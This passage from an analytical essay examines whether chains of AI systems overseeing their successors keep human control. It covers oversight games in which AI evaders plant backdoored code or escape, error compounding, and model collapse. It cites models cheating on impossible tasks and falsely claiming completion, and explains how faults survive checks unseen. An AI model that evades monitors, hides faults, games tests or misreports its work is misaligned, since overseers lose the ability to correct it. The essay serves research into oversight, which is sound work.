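| Mafia | Both improve, overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both improve, evader faster | 10.0% |
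| Wargames | Overseer improves, evader roughly flat | 9.4% |

The starting level matters as well as the slope. Debate and Wargames have similar slopes, but escapes were common in Wargames whichever model played the AI, so the AI side started from a high level. The team therefore recommends designing oversight tasks that give the overseer an initial advantage as well as a steeper slope. The overseer's estimated chances of success fall further as the gap widens, and are close to zero by about 1,000 points.

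A 400-point gap is large enough that people on Chatbot Arena would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The weakest and strongest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart, so every figure in the table depends on extending a fitted line beyond the models tested. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where the overseer's side has an estimated 10% chance of success, even though the strongest evaders did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The estimate may be right, but only if the evaders' steeper line keeps rising, and under the two-plateau theory such lines eventually go flat.

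### The half-life of control

Developers would not build such a chain only once. Suppose they run one at regular intervals of length τ, and each run has a probability p of failing in a way that permanently ends human control. Engels and colleagues write the chance of still having control after a time t as (1 − p)^(t/τ). The time until this chance falls to one half, the control half-life, is

τ × ln(1/2)/ln(1 − p).

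If p is 10%, the half-life is between six and seven runs. If p is 1%, it is 69 runs, or about 34 years with a run every six months. The half-life is about one run at the rate estimated for Debate, the most favourable of the four games.

The half-life is proportional to τ, so running chains half as often doubles the half-life. Engels and colleagues think policy and system design might significantly reduce how often such risks are taken, which may be easier than making each run safer. They also compare the problem with nuclear power, where the United States requires the annual risk of reactor core damage to stay below one in 10,000. To meet that standard with two runs a year, p would have to be below 0.005%.

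### What the multiplication leaves out

Engels and colleagues measured single games and multiplied the results, without testing a whole chain. Their calculation assumes that a system becomes a trustworthy overseer once its own overseer has won. But a judge who picks the right side of a debate has only answered one question correctly. The games involved no training, so they provide no direct evidence about whether a system whose overseer has won is safe to put in charge of the next one.

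It is also unclear how many games a real link corresponds to. A system that writes software may have thousands of chances to plant a flaw, and Engels and colleagues point out that an error rate below 1% could be disastrous in code for an organisation critical to national security. But one clear catch might be enough to expose a dishonest system, and an overseer that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of catching such a system at least once in twenty independent attempts. Depending on which description fits, the estimates could be far too high or far too low.

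The formula also treats every failure as final. Suppose people notice half of all failed links and run those links again, with the same chance of success each time. In the example with a general gap of 500, the chance that the two-link chain holds would rise from 18% to 36%, and the chance for the four-link chain from 14% to 32%. Voting among several overseers could also repair failures. Long chains benefit most from repair, so the case for keeping chains short weakens if people can detect failures in time, which is far from certain when a system hides them.

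The formula also assumes that links fail independently, which can make its estimate of the risk too high or too low. If two links each hold half the time and always fail together, both hold half the time, not a quarter of the time as the formula predicts. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a chain safer than the formula suggests, though they do harm when one check is supposed to back up another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a problem with correlated evidence that would make it hard to replace the independence assumption with a measured figure.

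A link's chance of holding may also depend on what has gone wrong before. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a boss and a worker who repeatedly exchange orders and information, with each exchange slightly garbled at random. A boss with poor information asks worse questions and gets worse answers. When the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, control varied but never collapsed. When poor questions worsened the answers slightly more than proportionally, control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten runs, at unpredictable times. The simulation follows only one link over time, and they say that such a simplified model proves nothing. But it gives a reason to doubt that an overseer who has kept control for a long time will keep the same chance of success.

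Later experiments only partly support the assumption that more generally capable models are better overseers. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) used a small version of Mafia and found no uniform advantage for larger models. Grok 3 Mini, a cheap and lightweight model, detected the hidden opponent 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model at the time, did so 50.6% of the time, about the rate expected from random voting. A developer might therefore do better to choose overseers for skill at overseeing than for general ability.

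*SocialGym* (2026) compared ten models across 18 competitive games. Six hidden-role games, the same type of game as Mafia, were enough to reproduce the overall ranking, which fits the idea that the games draw on a common ability. But in games where players choose from a table of payoffs, a small Gemma model came second and a version three times its size came last. The models' ratings were also much more spread out in open-ended games than in single-round games. If oversight works the same way, a capability gap will matter more over months of work than in one short audit.

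The original experiments used only models from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published a replication of the four games with newer ones. In its review of earlier work, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) includes the finding that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap grows. It also lists a result that seems to point the other way. When a lie detector helped to oversee Llama 3 models, undetected deception fell from 34% with the smallest model to 14% with the largest. Those figures assume a detector that catches 99% of lies at every model size, though the trend held for detectors that catch at least 80%. The games were meant to measure whether a weaker overseer could keep a detector that accurate as the gap widens.

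*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of oversight during training, where the detector flags suspicious answers while people or models label the data. A link in a real chain would work more like this than like a game of Mafia.

The evaders in the games also differ from the systems that worry people most in that they were prompted to evade. *Did you lie?* (2026) compared lie detectors on models told to deceive and on models that had learned deceptive behaviour in training. Detectors generally worked better on more capable models, but all except those that use a second model as a judge did much worse on the trained deceivers. One detector missed a behaviour in a trained model but worked well when researchers prompted a model to produce the same behaviour, so the training itself probably defeated it.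 If overseers in games have the same weakness, their success rates against prompted evaders overstate how well they would do against trained ones.

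## What is lost when one system is trained on another's output

A chain can lose part of its target even if none of its systems is trying to evade oversight and no judge has blind spots that reward bad answers. Many links consist of training one system to copy another, and such copies are rarely exact. The copying error can be much larger than a learner's test results suggest.

### How one wrong step leads to others

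In imitation learning, a model is trained on a teacher's demonstrations to predict the teacher's next step. Suppose a model learns to fill in tax returns by copying an accountant, and each return takes 100 steps. In situations that appear in the accountant's records, the model gets one step in 1,000 wrong. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would average 0.1 mistakes per return. But if it enters a pension in the wrong box, the half-finished return is unlike any in the records. The model has no examples of how to continue from there, so it may get every later step wrong too.

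Let T be the number of steps and ε the error rate in the teacher's situations. As long as Tε is small, the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is about ε. A mistake at the first step can spoil all T steps, a mistake at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is then about

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is 5 per return instead of 0.1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. If no step can cost more than 1, the learner's expected cost exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some tasks the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

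T counts the steps in one task, not the links in a chain. The bound matters for chains because it applies to the new error introduced at each link that works by imitation. A developer who tests the model on the accountant's own cases would measure an error rate of 0.1%, while the rate in use could be 5%.

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose asking the teacher about the situations that the learner actually reaches. Their method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), starts with ordinary demonstrations. The learner then attempts the task, the teacher marks the right next step in every situation it reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. Repeating this builds up examples of how to recover from the learner's own mistakes. With enough rounds, the extra loss falls to about uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the teacher takes over straight afterwards.

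The proof replaces the teacher with the learner one step at a time. Each of the T replacements matters only if the learner disagrees with the teacher, which happens with an average probability of ε, and each disagreement adds at most u to the cost. If the accountant could correct the misplaced pension within three steps, u would be about 3 and the extra cost about 0.3. If the mistake is irreversible, such as sending the wrong return to the tax office, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. Here ε is the error rate in the learner's situations, and it may be higher because those situations are messier than the accountant's.

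In a chain of AI systems, the teacher has to know the right step in situations it would never have got into itself, and a more capable learner may reach situations that the teacher does not understand. The guarantee also applies only to the learner's distance from the teacher, not to its distance from what the original overseer intended.

Language models face the same problem, because every word a model writes becomes part of the text it has to continue. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth, in the worst case, for a student model that trains only on its teacher's texts. In on-policy distillation, a method much like DAgger, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoRD*, found that this gives the student little correction on lines of reasoning that the teacher would follow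 but the student rarely tries. Before training, their students were 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher in situations the teacher reaches than in those they reached themselves. For a student with 4 billion parameters, 40 training steps of ordinary on-policy distillation removed 15.0% of the gap in situations the teacher reaches. The same number of steps removed 21.7% with a variant that sometimes replaces the student's next word with one the teacher rates more highly.

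Quadratic growth is a worst case, and some learners avoid it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied learners that minimise logarithmic loss, the usual training measure for language models. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner uses one set of parameters throughout and could in principle match the teacher exactly, then for a given number of demonstrations the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to T. In simulated walking and an Atari game, with the total reward held fixed, the shortfall did not grow with T. But language models usually vary their answers, and when the teacher does this, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable.

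Errors can be even worse for robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do. This can happen even in physical systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The result applies to simple, smooth learners that train only on demonstrations. In simulations, learners that committed to several actions at a time did better.

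### Imitations of groups of imitations

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether iterated amplification could survive imperfect copying. Christiano added replies throughout the text. He agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties but disagreed that they made the plan hopeless.

Yudkowsky grants that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. But training will produce what he calls a D-imitation, where D is the degree of imperfection that the scheme allows. The next round trains a model to imitate a group of D-imitations, which produces a DD-imitation. Yudkowsky would need to believe that both kinds reliably preserve the goodness of the original people, and he was unsure how quickly that goodness would be lost as the imitations became less exact.

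The risk from an imperfect copy depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. He would be less comfortable with a copy that merely passes for human, because it could have any flaw that people cannot detect. It is easy to check that a program solves Rubik's cubes, for instance, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Exact imitation is also harder than superior performance. Building a Go program that plays just like the master Shuusaku is harder than building one that beats him, so a system that can imitate people precisely may already be dangerously capable.

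Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said his plan does not rely on it. He expected the imitations to make mistakes "all over the place", and wanted even a much less capable copy to be well-intentioned. To find hidden flaws, he would use a more capable overseer that can examine the reasoning of the system it oversees, along with techniques for preventing the worst failures. He thought both were hard problems, and said he would largely give up on the approach if either proved impossible.

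This reply separates mistakes of competence from bad intentions, and the goal is to keep only the intentions intact. That would rule out some of the worst outcomes, but the plan also needs amplification to correct ordinary errors faster than distillation adds them. Christiano acknowledged that amplification would have to handle this problem too.

Yudkowsky also argued that a system made of well-meaning parts may not be well-meaning itself, even if every copy is perfect. He used the philosopher John Searle's example of a person who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The whole system can converse in Chinese, but the person inside cannot use it to order the food they like. In Christiano's scheme, many copies would each work for a day on a small piece of a problem, possibly without seeing the whole. Yudkowsky imagined workers who start the day knowing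 only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. Together they would have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based method for training neural networks. None of them would understand the result well enough to know whether it served a good purpose, so their good intentions could not guide it.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that good parts guarantee a good whole. He thought bad aims come from specific optimisation pressures and do not appear by themselves. He wanted to start with weak agents that are free of harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He thought the real disagreement was whether difficult thinking can be split into small pieces, and suggested testing this on simple tasks. His reply is a fair answer to the general argument, but it makes the plan depend on detecting harmful optimisation in a group whose members may not understand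 what the group is doing.

Yudkowsky also gives the example of a network that plays Go and finds somewhat better moves if it runs for more cycles. A developer trains another network to predict the first one's internal state after 100 cycles, runs the original from that state for 200 more, and so on. The developer hopes that each version will play to win because the original did. But if extra cycles stop helping at some point, later versions only find the move the original would eventually choose more quickly, and the process doesn't show whether that move loses. AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano used as a model of amplification, avoids this problem because the rules of the game determine who has won.

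Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos might well do so, but doubted that people who each live for one day would. Both assumed that without an outside measure of success, the end point depends on what the chain starts with, but they disagreed about whether that end point would be good.

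### When learners settle on their own assumptions

A theorem from the study of language makes this dependence precise. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, model how a language passes down the generations. Each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, infers which language produced them, and then speaks to the next. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each possible language h a probability P(h) before any evidence. After hearing data d, it updates this by Bayes' rule:

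P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

Griffiths and Kalish prove that if each learner picks its language at random according to these updated probabilities, the chance of a late learner speaking a given language approaches that language's prior probability. This holds whatever language the first teacher spoke.

If a learner's language is drawn from the prior, its sentences occur exactly as often as the next learner would have expected in advance. Averaging the next learner's updated probabilities over those sentences then gives back the prior, so the prior is a fixed point. The chain moves toward it because every learner applies the prior again, while the first teacher supplies sentences only once.

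Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages, which could stand for two styles of answering tax questions. Style A always sounds sure, and style B admits doubt. The styles give the same answer to half of all questions, and 5% of answers come out in the wrong style. Every model starts with a prior of 60% for A and 40% for B, and learns from a single answered question. The staff want B and teach it to model 1, and each later model learns from the one before it. With these numbers, Griffiths and Kalish's formulas give model 1 a 64% chance of using B. The chance falls to 50% for model 2, 44% for model 3 and 41% for model 5, and approaches 40%, the prior for B.

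If the steering error is the chance of not using B, this is exactly the linear model from earlier, with a gain of 0.40 and a fresh error of 0.36. Because the gain is well below 1, the chain settles within a few links, at an error of 0.60. More examples per link would slow the drift but not change the final error.

The result is worse if each model chooses the most probable style instead of picking at random. With the same numbers, the chance of using A ends at 95%, as it would for any prior between 50% and 95% in favour of A. A slight preference can therefore have the same effect as a strong one. Griffiths and Kalish note that some common ways of training neural networks can be interpreted as this kind of maximising.

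The theorem holds only if all learners share one prior and one way of learning, know how their data arise, and each learn only from the learner before them. The chain must also be able to move between languages. It could not do so if the two styles never agreed and no answer ever came out wrong, because each model could then identify its teacher's style with certainty, and B would last forever. No new information about the target may enter after the start, so staff who kept giving examples of B would prevent the drift to 40%.

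Having several teachers also changes the outcome. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated large populations in which each learner hears sentences from several speakers and chooses one language. One language became almost universal, and which one depended on the starting mix. With a 60% prior for one language, three sentences per learner and 5% noise, the less favoured language still became dominant if more than about 55% of the population spoke it at the start. A target that the learners' prior disfavours can therefore survive if enough teachers share it, though Smith cautions that more sophisticated learners might behave differently.

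People show a similar drift. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites an experiment in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from one another. Within four generations they converged on a straight upward line, whatever relationship the first person had seen.

Whether this harms a chain of AI systems depends on the learner's prior. The same pull toward the prior may have helped the strong models in Burns and colleagues' experiments outperform their weak supervisors. It removes errors when the prior is more accurate than the teacher's labels, but it can also remove an intention that is unlikely under the prior.

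### Training on generated data

When developers repeatedly train new models on text written by the previous model, rare content tends to disappear first. Suppose one tax question in 100 concerns a foreign treaty, and each model learns only from 100 questions and answers that the previous model wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions a treaty. If none does, the next model never writes about treaties, and neither does any later one. Larger samples delay this loss but cannot reverse it. Researchers call the general decline in variety and quality "model collapse".

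What happens to the original data makes a great difference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, review experiments and proofs in which models can collapse if generated data replaces the original data, whereas test error can stay bounded if each model trains on everything accumulated so far. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each model has to learn an average, such as the right level of confidence, and each batch of data adds an independent random error of typical size s. If every batch replaces the last, the error grows to about s√n, as in any chain with a gain of 1. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the pool, so it shifts the average by only 1/n of its error. The total variance is

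s²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds 1.65s². With s = 0.05, the typical error after 100 links is 0.06 instead of 0.5.

Accumulation is less effective against a constant bias. If the original batch is unbiased but each generated batch adds a bias of b, the pool's bias after n links is b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)). This sum grows without limit, though very slowly. With b = 0.01, the bias reaches 0.04 after 100 links, compared with 1 if each batch replaces the last.

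More complicated models have similar limits. Li and colleagues report that performance can still degrade if each model trains on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool of real and generated data. In some regression models, a mismatch between real and generated data causes a permanent error. Keeping a little of the original data can help even when not all earlier data is kept. When experimenters repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, it predicted text better when they retained 10% of the original data.

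In the tax example, the original data are the staff's own scores. Keeping those scores in every later training set is easy and should limit the random part of the copying error. But the scores cover only answers the staff could judge, and those answers will probably make up a smaller share of the work as models become more capable.

Guo and colleagues ran ten generations with two language models of about 7 billion parameters. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original base model trained on them. Because every generation started from the same parameters, any decline had to pass through the text. Among other things, they measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This consistency rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose and fell when the starting text was artificially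 regular, so cleaning up messy human text does not fully explain the rise. A developer who had stopped after three generations would have concluded that the process was improving the model.

Guo and colleagues also tried keeping only 70% of the passages each time. Choosing them at random did not prevent the later decline, but having a larger model choose the best 70% did. That model tested whether a reader could answer questions from each passage and summarise it faithfully. Filtering can therefore prevent the decline when it tests whether the text serves its purpose, though the chain of systems then depends on the judge.

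A chain of model outputs can keep changing even without any training. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a text or translate it back and forth. Some runs ended up repeating a small set of sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment ended. The outcome depended partly on the starting sentence and on how much randomness the model used when choosing words.

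### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers also train models on their own outputs to make them more consistent. They might ask a model to improve its first draft and then train it to produce the improved version straight away, or train it to give the same answer however someone words the question. These methods are cheap because they need few human labels, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

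Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven of these methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They made 108 flawed models by giving open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four flaws. They then applied consistency training and measured the flaw again. The last column gives the average change, in percentage points, for a method that trains a model so that its internal activity on a leading question matches its activity on a neutral version.

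| Flaw | Runs in which the flaw shrank | Change from matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how tasks are scored | 63% | −55.2 |
| Broad bad behaviour learned from narrow bad examples | 72% | −17.2 |
| Relying on accidental patterns in the data | 50% | +9.5 |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer (sycophancy) | 25% | +18.8 |

One round of the same training had a gain below 1 for some flaws and above 1 for others. Africa and Mani suggest that enforcing consistency removes brittle flaws but not stable ones. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, whereas models exploited loopholes in many different ways. Between a small and a large model given the same prompts, loophole answers differed about ten times as much as sycophantic ones.

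Many of the methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this selection increases a flaw if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and reduces the flaw if they are less likely to. In most of their cases, scores were only weakly related to the flaws. Training on a single unselected answer reduced loophole-seeking about as much as training on the highest-scoring one, so most of that benefit seems to come from retraining on the model's own answers. Training on unselected answers changed sycophancy by only −0.7 points, but choosing the answer in which the model was most confident raised it by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its drafts raised it by 7.8.

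The effect also depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in a base model but hardly changed in versions already trained on human feedback. Earlier studies had found that some of these methods reduce sycophancy, but those studies began with ordinary models, whose answers to neutral questions were mostly honest. Consistency training apparently tends to strengthen whichever stable behaviour is already dominant. This would be a reason to fix such flaws before the training begins, as Africa and Mani recommend.

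A more capable teacher did not necessarily help. Training removed more of the loophole-seeking when Africa and Mani replaced some of the labels with ones from an unflawed model of the same size, but less when the replacements came from a model almost nine times larger. As a side effect, the average score on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

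These experiments used deliberately created flaws and covered only one round of consistency training. They did not include models that scheme against their overseers, though Africa and Mani expect scheming to be a stable flaw too.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another's output may also acquire the other's traits, even when that output appears unrelated to them, provided the two share a base model. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning.

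A short calculation suggests why the shared base matters. Suppose training has changed the teacher's parameters from the base by a small amount δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jδ, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each output to each parameter. If the student starts at the same base and takes one small training step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its parameters change by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number. The inner product of this change with δ is η|Jδ|², which cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's own change, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the student starts from a different base, because the two models' parameters no longer correspond.

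The calculation does not predict how far the student will move or whether a particular trait will appear. Africa and Mani tried to include subliminal learning among the flaws they studied but dropped it because they could not produce it reliably across models and datasets. It is therefore unclear how much it affects ordinary distillation. Where it does occur, removing every visible sign of a flaw from the training data may not stop the flaw from spreading, and a student with a different base model might be safer.

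## Errors the overseer cannot see

Copying errors can occur anywhere. Once developers keep only the systems that pass a check, all the remaining errors are ones the check misses, so they are no longer a random sample.

Suppose developers have 100 candidate versions of model 1, each with one fault, and a check that catches 90% of faults. They discard the 90 versions that fail. Running the check again on the remaining ten catches none of their faults, so a developer who trusts a clean result because the check is "90% reliable" will be wrong about all ten.

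Developers usually retrain a failing system until it passes. Retraining may repair the fault, or it may only change it into a form that the check misses. If retraining repairs 80% of the caught faults and disguises the rest, 72 of the 90 failing versions become sound and 18 join the ten faulty versions that passed at first. The number of hidden faults therefore rises from ten to 28.

One of the systems that passed then becomes the next checker. Suppose there are 100 kinds of fault and the staff miss ten. Model 1 learned what counts as a fault from the staff's verdicts, so it misses the same ten. Its own flaws make it miss a tenth of the other 90, so it recognises 81. If each later model also misses a tenth of the kinds its checker recognises, model 5 recognises about 53 and model 10 about 31. This is Williamson's arithmetic for firms, with a surviving share of 0.9 per link. But every system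 passed its check, so no overseer sees the decline.

The result is much better if a capable checker can rediscover faults that its overseer missed, much as the strong models of Burns and colleagues outperformed their weak supervisors. If each new checker rediscovers half the kinds of fault its overseer missed and misses a tenth of the rest, the number of missed kinds levels off at about 18.

Scores have a similar effect to pass marks. Suppose the staff score several candidates and keep the highest scorer, and each score is the candidate's real quality plus a random judging error that varies as much as real quality does. If both follow a normal distribution, judging error makes up half of the winner's lead over the average candidate, on average. The staff overrate the winner by an average of 1.1 standard deviations when they choose from 10 candidates, 1.8 from 100 and 2.7 from 10,000. The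 winner's real quality rises by the same amounts, so choosing the highest scorer is still worthwhile. But the judging errors average zero only across all candidates. The winner's score is biased upward, and this bias adds up along a chain if later judges overrate the same things.

Human review may also get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who supervise AI agents for long periods lose the skills and attention they need for the job. Tired reviewers approve plans quickly if the explanation is fluent. If developers then treat those approvals as evidence of success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review rarer still. The paper has evidence for parts of this loop, but presents the whole loop as a risk it has not measured.

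One proposed remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. This is a good way to tell whether the reviewer is paying attention, but it is a poor test for the faults that survive selection, because it only covers errors that someone has already thought of.

### Safety evidence from the previous system

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, applies this worry to chains in which each system does research on how to steer the next. They imagine agent N working with people to gather the evidence that agent N+1 is safe. That evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that agent N+1 is not scheming, that is, not pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy agent N+1, which then helps assess agent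 N+2.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with failures that look like success. They assume for the sake of argument that no agent sabotages the research, and they set aside the case in which researchers cannot find a way to align the next agent and know they have failed.

Some research tasks are easy to check, such as proving a theorem. Others have no clear criteria but cause little trouble, because people judge them well anyway. For example, almost anyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though few could define exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are those that have no clear criteria and that people systematically get wrong.

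One such task is deciding what a test result implies. Nobody can safely give a powerful agent a real chance to do serious harm to see what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on models deliberately given flaws. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to the real agent.

Another is combining pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, or a 0.1% chance of scheming. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false and the papers are worthless,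 the chance of scheming is about 5%, about fifty times higher. The assessment can be this far off even if nobody made a mistake in any of the ten papers.

Human researchers face these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors made by AI would be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of a test to the model taking it. Because agents share weights and training data, their errors are likely to be more correlated than those of human researchers. They also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between results become harder to trace. Lastly, a method for aligning a very capable system may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

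An agent can work carefully, with no bad intentions, and still repeat the errors that its reviewers let through, because it learned its standards from their flawed approvals. Agents may later design the measures of alignment that other agents try to improve, and a flaw in such a measure spreads to all the research that relies on it. Reviewers with the same blind spots then approve the resulting assessment.

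Today's errors are often cruder than this. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. They think many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on such corrections, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

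The most direct reply is that not all alignment research depends on this sort of judgement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks exist for these failures, so fixes can be tested without relying on a fallible human's judgement. The best fixes also held up on tests that the agents had not optimised against, which is the right kind of evidence because a fault that training has hidden from one test may still show up in another. But somebody had to decide what counts as deception in the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

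In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is optimistic about experimental alignment research because it resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He thinks some other kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He expects AI agents to become good at running experiments, but counts designing measures as conceptual work, which offers no verifiable sign of progress. Developers might be better at building training methods that work than at measuring whether they have worked. If so, optimising for the best available measure could give worse results than following their best guess.

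These replies narrow the argument considerably. They suggest that agents could safely do many of the experiments as long as people decide what to measure and what the results mean. Bowkis and colleagues describe much the same division of labour as an early stage of automation, but point out that even routine experiments require judgement, for example in choosing which behaviours to look for. To measure how serious the problem is, they propose using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, so that the experts' verdicts reveal which errors the non-experts miss.

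### Alignment as feedback control

A more optimistic view is that errors along a chain need not be small or well understood, as long as someone keeps correcting them. Millidge (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, compares recursive self-improvement to a flight to Mars. Engineers who could only aim a rocket at launch would always miss, because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow into errors of millions of kilometres. Real spacecraft reach Mars because they measure and correct their deviations on the way. Millidge thinks much pessimism about alignment comes from assuming there will be no later correction, so that the first system's values have to be exactly right.

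Feedback makes the starting error less important and works even with a rough model of the process. The controller can also be far simpler than what it controls, as a thermostat is simpler than the flow of heat through a house. This matters for a chain whose overseers are less capable than the systems they oversee.

A feedback controller needs a target (the set-point), a sensor that measures the distance from it, and a way to reduce that distance. For AI systems, Millidge suggests using behavioural tests and interpretability methods as sensors, and correcting the model through further training or direct changes to its internal activity. These corrections can be crude, but they must move the system toward the target.

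The linear error model shows both the promise of this and its main weakness. Suppose a chain has a gain of 1.2 and a fresh error of 0.01, and after each link the staff measure the new system's overconfidence and remove half of it. The gain for overconfidence falls to 0.6, and the error settles at about 0.013 instead of growing without limit. Now suppose that mistakes about foreign treaties have the same gain and fresh error, but nobody measures them. The error from these mistakes still passes 1 at the 17th link, while the staff see only the small, stable error in overconfidence.

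Readers of Millidge's essay raised versions of this difficulty. One objected that people have only a vague idea of an AI system's set-point and cannot reliably detect how close a model is to it. This reader argued that with a reliable sensor, developers could simply train the model until it reached the target, and that without one, control theory cannot help because "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them". Another objected that engineers know the physics of spaceflight, but nobody knows the equivalent for self-improvement.

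Feedback often works with rough sensors, so demanding a reliable one is a little too strong. But a rough sensor is more dangerous for AI than for heating, because a model trained against a test may learn to pass it without getting any better, while a room's temperature does not adapt to the thermometer. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to decide when to stop and investigate. Even then, if they keep changing a system until those tests find no faults, they are selecting for faults that the tests miss.

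A third reader thought Millidge had misread the pessimists, whose argument does not depend on small deviations growing. In their view, the first system may already have the wrong goals and cooperate only because it is too weak to gain from doing otherwise. A sensor that measures behaviour would then show almost no error until the systems became capable enough to act differently, and by then correction might be impossible. The reader was more hopeful than the pessimists and agreed that feedback deserves more attention.

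### What one proof needs to observe

Convergence does have a proof in at least one kind of oversight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, show how weaker overseers can hold a stronger agent's average rate of harm close to a chosen level. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and scores their usefulness. One option is always a safe baseline, such as doing nothing. The overseers score every option too, and the penalty for an action is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

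usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ is the level of caution. After each step, the controller observes the harm h on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds η(h − α) to λ. Here α is the average harm that the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. Caution therefore rises after harmful steps and falls after harmless ones.

At some level of caution, L, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness. From there up, the system always takes the baseline, which does no harm, so λ falls again. A single step can raise λ by at most η, so if λ starts no higher than L + η, it never goes above that. But the changes in λ also add up to a record of past harm. After n steps, λ has moved from its starting value λ₀ by η × (total harm − αn). Since λ cannot exceed L + η, it follows that

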